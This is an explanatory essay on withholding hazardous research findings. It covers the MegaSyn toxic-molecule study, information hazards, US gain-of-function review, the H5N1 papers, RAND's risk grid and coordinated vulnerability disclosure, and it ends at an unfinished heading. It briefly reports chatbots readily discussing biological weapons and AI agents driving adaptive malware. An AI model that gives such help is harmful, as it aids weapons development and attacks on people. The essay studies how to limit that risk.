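# Controlled-access release of hazardous AI research findings, and the risk of leaks that remains

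## What is a hazardous research finding, and what does controlled release mean?

A research finding is hazardous if it could help someone do serious harm. Controlled-access release means sharing such a finding, or its dangerous part, only with vetted recipients who have accepted conditions, instead of publishing it in full. "Finding" here means any product of research that carries knowledge, such as a result, a method, a dataset, a piece of code or the description of a flaw. Biologists and software-security researchers have argued for decades over which findings to treat this way. Artificial intelligence has widened the debate, because AI tools can now produce hazardous findings quickly and because some hazardous findings are about AI systems themselves.

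### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases with MegaSyn, a program that generates new molecules and scores them. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to explain how someone might misuse such software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tested this by directing the program towards toxic molecules resembling VX, a nerve agent, and leaving it running overnight. In under six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it generated 40,000 substances, including VX and other known chemical weapons. Many of the unfamiliar molecules scored as more toxic than VX.

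Urbina and Ekins did not narrow the list any further by computer, and they made none of the substances. In 2022 they published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and the Swiss arms-control specialist Cédric Invernizzi, and the team briefed the White House's science office. The commentary included the idea, the number of candidates and how toxic the software predicted them to be. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the four withheld the operational detail.

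Specialists disagree about how much danger the list represents. Its scores are predictions rather than measurements, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that theoretical possibilities did not work in practice. Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that someone would still have to synthesise the compound and handle it safely, which is harder for a substance whose properties nobody has studied. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that an attacker would find the traditional agents easier than a new design. They had little motive to play down the original study, since Invernizzi co-authored both papers. These objections don't change how easy the search was,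 and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* locates the hazard in that ease rather than in any particular molecule. The case is still the standard example. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* mentioned the 40,000 molecules in its headline in September 2026, though it also reported that a fair number of scientists think present safeguards are enough.

### The parts of a finding

The 2022 study was really several things, and its authors could decide about each of them separately:

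- **That it is possible.** A drug-design program can search for poisons. Anyone who has heard of the study knows this much.
- **The result.** This comes in a coarse form (40,000 candidates, many with a predicted toxicity above that of VX) and a fine one, the structures themselves.
- **The method.** An outline tells a reader what sort of change the team made. Working instructions would tell the reader how to repeat it.
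- **The data.** Here it was openly available before the study began.
- **The code.** MegaSyn is the company's own commercial tool.

The authors disclosed the possibility, the coarse result and the outline. They recommended an intermediate approach for the field at large. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) includes one of their proposals, that developers let the public query a model through a controlled interface and supply code and data only on request.

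This division is awkward because another team with comparable software could probably regenerate a similar list from the outline alone, if the run took a bit of programming and one night. Withholding the structures protects against people who lack such software or the skill to use it.

Withholding code does not prove that researchers have thought about misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents built to attack computer systems. Half of the papers released their source code or prompts. Of these, 70% acknowledged that the work was dual-use, meaning that someone could turn legitimate research to harm, compared with 44% of the rest. The papers that withheld their code and prompts took no other concrete countermeasure, and some may have done so only because researchers are often reluctant to share code.

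### Findings made with AI and findings about AI

The toxic molecules are a finding about chemistry, made with AI as a tool. A finding about AI, by contrast, describes what an AI system can do or how it fails. For example, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents evidence that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, can drive self-spreading malware that adapts as it goes. The researchers omitted some operational details or described them only abstractly, discussed the threat with several Canadian government bodies before publication, and promised to release their test environment openly.

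Safety evaluation results are also findings about AI, and they too can be separated into parts. An evaluator may hold a score, the test tasks, the techniques that drew a dangerous ability out of the model, and a risk estimate based on all of these. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts abroad, treats results, detailed methods and risk estimates as separate categories. The level of detail matters even within one category, since sharing full results would build trust between institutes but might damage relations with the model's developer.

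*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several levels of public disclosure. A developer can confirm only that an independent review took place, without revealing what the reviewers found. A standard rating would let readers compare developers if the assessments were similar enough. If a report were published, the developer could request redactions, but the evaluators would keep editorial control.

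The evidence for a finding about AI can itself be hazardous. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some of his conversations with chatbots to show how readily they discussed biological weapons, but withheld others as too dangerous. A sceptic would want to see the withheld transcripts, but publishing them would also release the chatbots' answers.

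A description of a model's failings becomes less useful to an attacker once the developer retrains the model or puts filters around it, unless people have already downloaded the model and run their own copies. There is no similar fix for a finding that describes a toxic molecule, so it remains useful to an attacker.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for the general problem. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition excludes misinformation. Three of the many kinds in Bostrom's typology bear on the release of research.

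A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea may be enough to guide a developer with the right training, and sometimes just showing that something can be done encourages others to attempt it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, so anyone who points out the best ones makes the adversary's search easier.

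In these terms, Urbina and his co-authors withheld the data hazard but released the idea hazard, and they deliberately drew a great deal of attention to it. King's College London quotes them as hoping to raise awareness among drug-discovery companies, most of which had never considered misuse. Whether this was the right choice depends on who learned of the hazard from them. The warning was new to many chemists in industry, and perhaps also to a few people who might use the idea to cause harm.

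The attention hazard also complicates a common defence of publishing, that the information is already public. A second copy of a public recipe adds little, but on Bostrom's account a prominent new paper can still raise the risk by drawing attention to an obscure idea. Clumsy attempts at suppression can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

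### From full publication to not doing the work

Researchers have a range of options, which run here from the least restrictive to the most.

*Full publication* lets anyone check the work and every defender use it, but it withholds nothing from attackers. *Redaction* removes a finding's dangerous details before publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can influence the answers of AI search engines, combines the two. The researchers published their measurements, reasoning that manipulation services were already on sale, that defenders needed the numbers more than manipulators did, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem was without them. They withheld the templates for generating content because these would have saved manipulators work.

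Redaction protects details only until readers can fill them in, and it makes the work harder to check. Checking is already rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten AI alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, so the true share could be well above zero (the upper end of his confidence interval is about 28%), but it is unlikely to be high.

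An *embargo* keeps a finding from the public for an agreed period, usually so that someone can prepare a defence. Software-security researchers, for example, routinely tell the maker of a flawed program about the flaw before they tell everyone else. An embargo helps prevent misuse before the defence is ready, but it also leaves the people at risk uninformed, and it achieves little if no defence is coming.

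*Controlled access* lets vetted specialists work with material that is withheld from everyone else. Urbina and his colleagues suggested waiting lists and credential checks before anyone could access models, data or code open to misuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules were premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Vetting also excludes capable people who lack the right affiliation, and each person admitted adds to the risk of a leak.

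*Classification* means that a government places the finding under secrecy law, with legal penalties for disclosure. This protects the finding more strongly than a researcher's promise, but it also hides the finding from nearly everyone who might correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that data on AI and biological or chemical weapons is often classified, especially data on use by states, and gives this as one reason the size of the risk remains so uncertain.

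The last option is *not doing the work*, or doing it and keeping no record, so that there is no result to steal. Urbina and Ekins stopped halfway through their study. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to, because they had shown the threat and should not have pushed it further. But stopping left the study unable to answer critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wanted to know whether any of the new molecules would work as a weapon. Finding out would have meant doing the dangerous part of the work. Evaluators of AI systems often compromise by testing whether a model helps people with a similar but harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. They then have to argue that the result also applies to the harmful task.

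### Why release cannot be undone

Researchers can publish a withheld finding later, but they cannot take back one that others have already read and copied. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make this problem worse, because systems that generate knowledge rapidly could spread dangerous information irreversibly.

Simple algebra shows when this asymmetry favours waiting. Suppose that a finding has a probability *p* of being harmful on balance. Publishing it does net harm *H* if it is harmful and brings a benefit *B* if it is not, so the expected value of publishing at once is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. If the holders instead wait until they learn which case they are in, and publish only if the finding is harmless, the delay reduces the benefit by *d* and the expected value is (1 − *p*)(*B* − *d*). Waiting is better whenever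 *pH* > (1 − *p*)*d*. With a one per cent chance of harm, this means that *H* must be more than 99 times *d*, a condition that is easy to meet for a finding about pandemic pathogens.

The calculation assumes that the holders will learn something by waiting and that the finding will stay secret in the meantime. However, someone may leak it, or another team may reach it independently. A decision to withhold can be reversed, but later publication does not undo harm to someone whom an earlier warning would have protected. Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research addresses part of this problem by attaching a re-evaluation date to each restriction, so that a temporary measure does not become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

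### Where the practice came from

On the eve of the Second World War, physicists debated whether to keep their results secret. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that Leó Szilárd raised the question with colleagues after seeing that a nuclear chain reaction could make a weapon. Others published their results, including Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris in 1939. By 1940 physicists in the United States were voluntarily withholding papers on fission. The government later took over that decision, and it now classifies most American research on nuclear weapons. Biologists faced a similar problem after 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined DNA from two species of bacteria and, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, frightened colleagues who foresaw dangerous new organisms. The conference at Asilomar, California, followed in 1975. Tomašev and colleagues cite it, together with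 the later dispute over bird flu papers, as a precedent for restricting the spread of knowledge. It is an imperfect precedent because the scientists at Asilomar mostly restricted the research itself, agreeing on which experiments to postpone and how to contain the rest.

The usual reference point in AI is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a paper and a small version of the model, withheld the full version because of possible misuse, and released progressively larger versions until the full one came out that November. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that the debate about AI had borrowed its ideas from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps the defence, and warned against assuming the same of AI research. They argued that whether publication helps attackers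 or defenders more varies by field, and depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would have made the discovery anyway.

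## How does biosecurity review decide what to withhold?

Reviewers of biological research can intervene when a scientist applies for funding, while the experiments are running, or when a manuscript reaches a journal. Strictly speaking, they decide whether to withhold findings only at the journal stage. American policy has moved steadily towards the earlier stages, when review can prevent a hazardous finding from being made.

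### The American rules since 2012

In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the life-science research they funded. The stated aim of the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) was to keep the benefits of such research while reducing the risk that someone misuses the resulting knowledge, products or technology. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to a summary by HHS, the federal health department. A second policy, in September 2014, had universities and other institutions review the research first because, according to HHS, they know best what goes on in their own laboratories.

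The seven categories have barely changed since. An experiment belongs to one of them if it could:

- make an agent more harmful;
- weaken immunity or a vaccine against it;
- help it resist treatment or escape detection;
- make it more stable or easier to spread;
- change which hosts it infects;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of this kind of research, traces most of them to a 2004 American advisory report. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he calls that report excellent and neglected.

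The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged and widened the earlier rules. Its first category still covered worrying experiments on listed agents. Its second covered experiments that would make any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, listed or not, spread more easily among people, cause worse disease or evade immunity. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, then withdrew its notice on carrying out the 2024 policy. By then,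 universities had written their plans for complying with it.

NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology.

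The rule in force in October 2026 is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July and published on 28 July. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but parts of it are not yet operational. Agencies have 90 days from approval, until 18 October, to set up a single federal review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until its requirements are ready. In early October neither federal deadline has passed, so a scientist with a borderline proposal may well be bound by the policy before there is a body to apply to.

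### A proposal's route through review

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, makes the first assessment. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must attest in writing whether the work meets, or could meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The work must involve a biological agent and risk one of the seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The definition no longer relies on a list of organisms. The U.S. Government defines an agent broadly enough to include almost any harmful microorganism, toxin or component of one, and a footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. The government counts an information hazard among the possible consequences, so knowledge alone can bring an experiment under the rule.

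"Potential" is also defined to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

If the answer is yes or maybe, the investigator and a committee at their institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits, which goes to the funding agency. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is interested, the committee and investigator write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. These go to the federal review body, whose members will range from microbiologists and physicians to specialists in cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it, and the agency then decides.

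The obvious weakness of this process is that it starts with investigators reporting their own work. To address this, agencies must look for risky work that investigators failed to declare, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A laboratory that gives a false answer can lose its federal funding for up to five years. An investigator whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours.

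The policy is much vaguer about how reviewers should weigh benefit against misuse. They must assess both, and should count a contribution to vaccines or treatments in a project's favour, but the policy sets no scale or threshold. It is more definite about what can be funded. An agency may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all, but it may fund potential cases once the review body is satisfied that the experiments, changed if necessary, will not amount to dangerous gain-of-function research.

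None of the review outcomes under the US policy allows an experiment while restricting its results. Under the policy's one paragraph on publication, authors describe their precautions to a journal if the journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A risk plan may include warning the publisher before submission, and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary of the policy, adds that the government does not intend to impede publishing. The policy therefore has detailed rules on which experiments to fund but leaves most of the decision about withholding to authors, institutions and editors.

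The American Society for Microbiology objects to how much research remains prohibited. It argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down these categories of research will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend on safer facilities and training. The rules also leave a gap, because institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow them.

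### The bird flu papers

In the case of the 2011–12 bird flu papers, the question of withholding came up only after the research was done. Two NIH-funded teams had separately altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier described his work at a conference before sending his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

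The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. In December 2011 the board announced its unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members thought the possible harm was unusually large, because a virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as seasonal flu could cause a pandemic. The government agreed and promised to find a way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

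The US government did not find a way to share the redacted details of the flu papers with only the laboratories that needed them. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in dozens of countries qualified, then keep the details from spreading further. The law added to the difficulty. American export controls exempt research intended for publication, so redacting the papers could have brought the details under those controls, and documents held by the federal government can be subject to freedom-of-information requests. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered a small group in Geneva, most of them flu specialists. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers had by then agreed to pause this line of work.

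The board met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, after further clarification. One reason was that the revised papers did not seem to offer information that would immediately enable misuse. Another was that Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board also cited new evidence suggesting that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild viruses, and said that international cooperation on flu depended on the free sharing of information. It urged the government to build a system for controlled access, which did not yet exist.

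One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that soon became public that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. He may have been right about the agenda, but the board's options had also changed since December, when it compared full publication with redaction plus a way to share the details with specialists. By March there was no way to do that, so redaction would have kept the details from everyone, including people who might use them for surveillance.

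Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology under European rules, and required a licence. This gave the Dutch government a veto, which the American board never had. Fouchier objected that the work was basic research, which the rules exempt, but he applied and received the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving unsettled whether a journal article counts as an export.

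The first US dual-use policy came out on the day the board reconvened, and Patterson (2012), an NIH official, presented both to research administrators that June in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, repeat an argument by Snyder and co-authors that the board was meant to advise on difficult experiments as they arose but has not done so since the H5N1 dispute. Wain-Hobson reads the 2026 policy as prohibiting the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments altogether, in which case there would be no results to redact.

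### RAND's questions and scores

Atanda and colleagues work at RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, and they wrote their framework first of all for its own Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The framework deals with information only, leaving aside organisms and equipment, and it includes the intermediate options that the American policy lacks. A research team answers two forms, one with its proposal and the other within eight weeks of starting and before the project's midpoint. It then repeats both at the end, before publication, in case the work produced something unexpected. The first takes under half an hour and the second about an hour. In order, the forms cover:

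1. whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing one (a "no" ends the first form here);
2. what the information is, what harm it could do, who could exploit it, and how severe the harm would be;
3. how the team would reduce the risk, and how it plans to share its results;
4. what good the same information could do, both against the harm in question and elsewhere, and what people would lose if the team restricted it or never produced it;
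5. in the second form, the hazard again in more detail, including how novel and accessible the information is;
6. how likely the risks are, in four questions scored from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain);
7. what anyone could do about the consequences, which takes in export controls, preventing misuse, detecting it early and tracing who did it.

"I don't know" is an acceptable answer to the last group of questions, because few biologists can judge whether investigators could trace an attack. The organisation's leaders review the answers and can consult a panel of internal and outside experts, but the leaders make the final decision.

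They average the likelihood scores and, separately, a set of consequence scores that run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). After an adjustment that the framework calls anchoring, they look up the pair in a five-by-five grid, which gives one of four results:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, and publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
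| High | Proceed, but release nothing publicly and share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose a team uses AI to design an enzyme that removes grass stains in cold water. Nobody could do much harm with it, so the team answers "no" to the first question and publishes everything.

Now suppose the team also finds that its designs work like the natural enzyme but have such different sequences that the usual software for recognising that enzyme family misses them. The enzyme is as harmless as before, but the method might also work on dangerous proteins (Microsoft researchers have studied a real version of this problem). The first answer therefore changes to "maybe". Under harm, the team writes that the method could help someone disguise a dangerous protein, and under benefit, that the makers of recognition software need to know about the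 gap. If the team scores likelihood at 3 and consequence at 2, as RAND does in its own illustration, the case falls in the intermediate group. The team would then publish the enzyme, its performance and the fact that the software missed it, but withhold the design method and the set of unrecognised sequences.

That seems about right, but the grid mattered less than the team's judgment in noticing that a detergent enzyme could pose a hazard at all and then separating the enzyme from the method. The table also omits an obvious step, telling the software makers privately, although RAND treats its recommendations as a starting point and would allow this. Private sharing has limits too. One member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

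The framework so far offers little evidence that this kind of review works. The team tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND's own projects, and the paper has not gone through peer review. The paper also warns that laboratories would need to adapt the framework.

### What changes when the work happens on a computer

A rule based on a list of organisms doesn't cover protein-design models or datasets, because they contain no organisms. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance for computational work. The 2026 policy dropped the list, which might have closed this gap, but it exempted "purely computational" research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rule applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring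 AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in the exempted research.

Oddly, the policy counts hazardous information about an agent as a harm when it comes out of a laboratory, yet lets a federally funded team design the same agent on a computer without any review. The policy would not cover the toxic-molecule search of 2022 or the invented enzyme.

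The case for the exemption is that much of computational biology is harmless, and that a design is a prediction, so anyone who wants to produce what it describes must still order DNA or make it. A check at that point would also catch people who never applied for a grant. Nextgov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the signatories of a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make the screening of DNA orders mandatory. But screeners have to recognise what a customer is ordering, so a finding about how designs escape recognition weakens the check that the exemption relies on.

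Some developers keep hazardous data out of a model's training set instead of withholding findings from readers. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models trained on DNA sequences had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. It used a well-studied phage that infects *E. coli* and poses no danger to people as its template. The developers of the models, called Evo, had also excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, so that the models would be bad at designing such viruses.

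How long such an omission lasts depends on who has the model, and anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. King and his colleagues gave the models extra training on relatives of their chosen phage to get usable designs, which suggests that someone with other data could undo at least part of the omission. That person would still need the data, the skill and a laboratory. A proposal for "biosecurity data levels" would restrict the data as well.

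The phage team made real viruses, so its project was not purely computational. Read literally, the 2026 definition of a biological agent includes even phages, because they kill bacteria, which are living organisms. The second part of the test, which requires serious consequences, keeps such a project out of the prohibited group. Now that the list has been dropped, much of the decision depends on judging whether the consequences would be serious.

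A company that tests how far its model can help with biological weapons has to tell the public something about the results without publishing a guide to the model's most useful answers. Anthropic let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, read the unredacted chemical and biological section of its February 2026 risk report. SecureBio then published its own review, which it described as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. Readers of the public version cannot check what is missing, but they can read the opinion of a reviewer who saw it. The UK government's AI Safety Institute also withheld details when it reported in May 2024 that several models answered expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. It kept the questions private, which protected them for later use, and identified the models only by colours,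 so readers could not tell which company's model had produced which results.

### Can reviewers estimate misuse?

All of these procedures require someone to estimate how likely misuse is, and there is reason to doubt that anyone can. A report on a joint pilot project by Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, went through long discussion of what was safe to publish. According to the National Academies, James Diggans of Twist concluded that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious could have outsized influence because the authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied.

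When a single objection is enough to remove a passage, review can remove many harmless ones. Suppose six reviewers read a harmless passage and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting. The passage survives only 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Real reviewers influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but the passage would still be more likely to be removed than if one reviewer decided alone. The bird flu board decided by majority, but under the single-objection rule that Diggans describes, its six dissenters would have kept Fouchier's methods out of print.

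Reviewers have few historical cases to calibrate against. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which took its methods from peer-reviewed journals and got as far as a rudimentary laboratory. The case shows that terrorists do read the literature, but the group failed to produce a weapon even with the papers, so a reviewer could use it to argue for either a high or a low score.

RAND's risk-scoring scale merges the two lowest probability ranges in a US intelligence directive, which together reach 20 per cent. Most misuse that worries biosecurity reviewers is far less likely than that, so nearly all of it would fall into the same category. RAND acknowledges that a chance of 0.01 per cent and one of 1 per cent can share a category. If the harm were a million deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. For unlikely but grave cases, RAND recommends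 setting the scoring grid aside and trying to calculate the expected harm directly.

Defenders of structured review reply that reviewers don't have to agree on a number if they can agree on what to look for. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and a framework people could use to defend their classifications. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) proposes objective criteria that human experts or AI systems could use to apply the new federal definition. Criteria like these should make verdicts more consistent, and they suit questions such as whether an experiment would change a virus's host range. They help less with whether anyone would act on the result, a question on which reviewers could agree and all be wrong.

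A decision can hold up even if the risk estimate behind it is poor. If the harm would be 9,999 times as great as the loss from delay, comparing expected losses favours withholding a finding once the probability of harm exceeds one in 10,000. Reviewers whose estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in ten can disagree about the number and still agree to wait. If their estimates range from one in a million to one in 1,000, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the decision depends on who the reviewers are.

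## How does cybersecurity review decide what to withhold, and for how long?

Unlike biosecurity reviewers, software-security researchers presume that almost every flaw will eventually become public, so they argue mostly about how long the person who found it should keep quiet, whom to tell in the meantime, and how much to publish afterwards. The finder, rather than a committee, usually decides, following customs called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under these customs, the finder tells the maker of the flawed software first and everyone else once there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

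### From the report to the technical details

A typical case goes like this:

1. **Report.** The finder writes privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce the problem and ideally a suggested fix. For open-source software the report goes to the maintainers, who may be volunteers.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The maker replies, tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes and tests a patch. Companies that package or host the software may receive it early, under embargo.
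4. **Deadline.** If the maker hasn't finished by a set date, the finder may publish anyway.
5. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch with an advisory, which normally carries a number from a public catalogue of flaws and a severity score out of ten.
6. **Technical detail.** Once users have had time to install the patch, the finder explains how the flaw works.

The process can stall early because much important software depends on very few people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group of volunteers and paid contractors who maintain PHP, the programming language behind most websites. They judge a report only after one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

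Researchers who find a flaw set a deadline for publishing it because software makers otherwise have little reason to hurry. The maker pays for the fix, while its customers suffer most of the harm if there isn't one, so a researcher who promised to stay silent until the patch came out might wait forever. With deadlines, however, researchers sometimes publish flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists. Google and Microsoft quarrelled over this in 2015, according to Tech Brew, when Google held to its 90-day deadline and published a Windows flaw. Microsoft's patch was due two days later. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers whose patches were almost ready.

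### How long is the wait?

Cybersecurity has no single standard for how long to withhold details of a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally published flaws 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero team gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. It cuts the 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

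Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (March 2026) sets out the company's rules for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. These include flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 90 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It generally waits 45 days after the patch before publishing the full technical details. The 135-day limit reported for Mythos's findings adds these two periods together, but the total wait is 135 days only if the patch arrives on the ninetieth day.

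| What happens | When the full details are due |
|---|---|
| Patch on day 20 | Day 65 |
| Patch on day 90 | Day 135 |
| Anthropic grants a 14-day extension, patch on day 104 | Day 149 |
| Attackers are already using a critical flaw, patch on day 7 | Day 52, or earlier if it would help defenders |
| No patch | No fixed day: the 45 days never begin, though Anthropic can share details from day 90 |

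So 135 days is neither a minimum nor a firm maximum, and Anthropic can extend the 45 days when a patch is unusually hard to deploy.

The starting date of the 90 days also matters. In an update on Glasswing, Anthropic describes the industry's convention as 90 days from a flaw's *discovery*. Anthropic's own policy doesn't define the first day, although the 30 days it allows a maintainer to reply run from the first report. The difference is trivial when a bug is reported the day after it is found, but it could be months for a company with thousands of findings in a queue. Only counting from the report gives the maintainer the full 90 days.

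### Proving that a withheld finding exists

Outsiders can't tell whether someone who claims to be withholding a finding really has one. Someone who keeps a finding secret may also struggle to show later that they had it all along. Cryptography partly solves both problems.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to create two different files with the same hash. A researcher can therefore write up a finding *m*, publish its hash *H*(*m*), and keep *m* secret. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes *m*, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

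This fails if *m* is easy to guess. Suppose the write-up contains only the name of one of 10,000 program files and one of 20 types of bug. An attacker could hash all 200,000 combinations almost instantly and find the one that matches the published hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random string *r* to the write-up before hashing, publish *H*(*m*, *r*), and reveal *r* along with *m* at the end.

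Anthropic (2026) uses hashes in this way on a public dashboard, whose ledger held 7,349 of them on 2 November. An entry consists of a hash and a date until the company has notified a maintainer. The company then adds the discovery date and severity ratings. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, so Anthropic can't commit to many guesses and then delete the wrong ones unnoticed.

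A hash proves only that whoever published it already had that exact file. It does not show that the flaw is real or that nobody else has found it. The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Someone who saved a copy of the ledger in June could confirm what it contained then, but not what it contained earlier.

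### When a government finds the flaw

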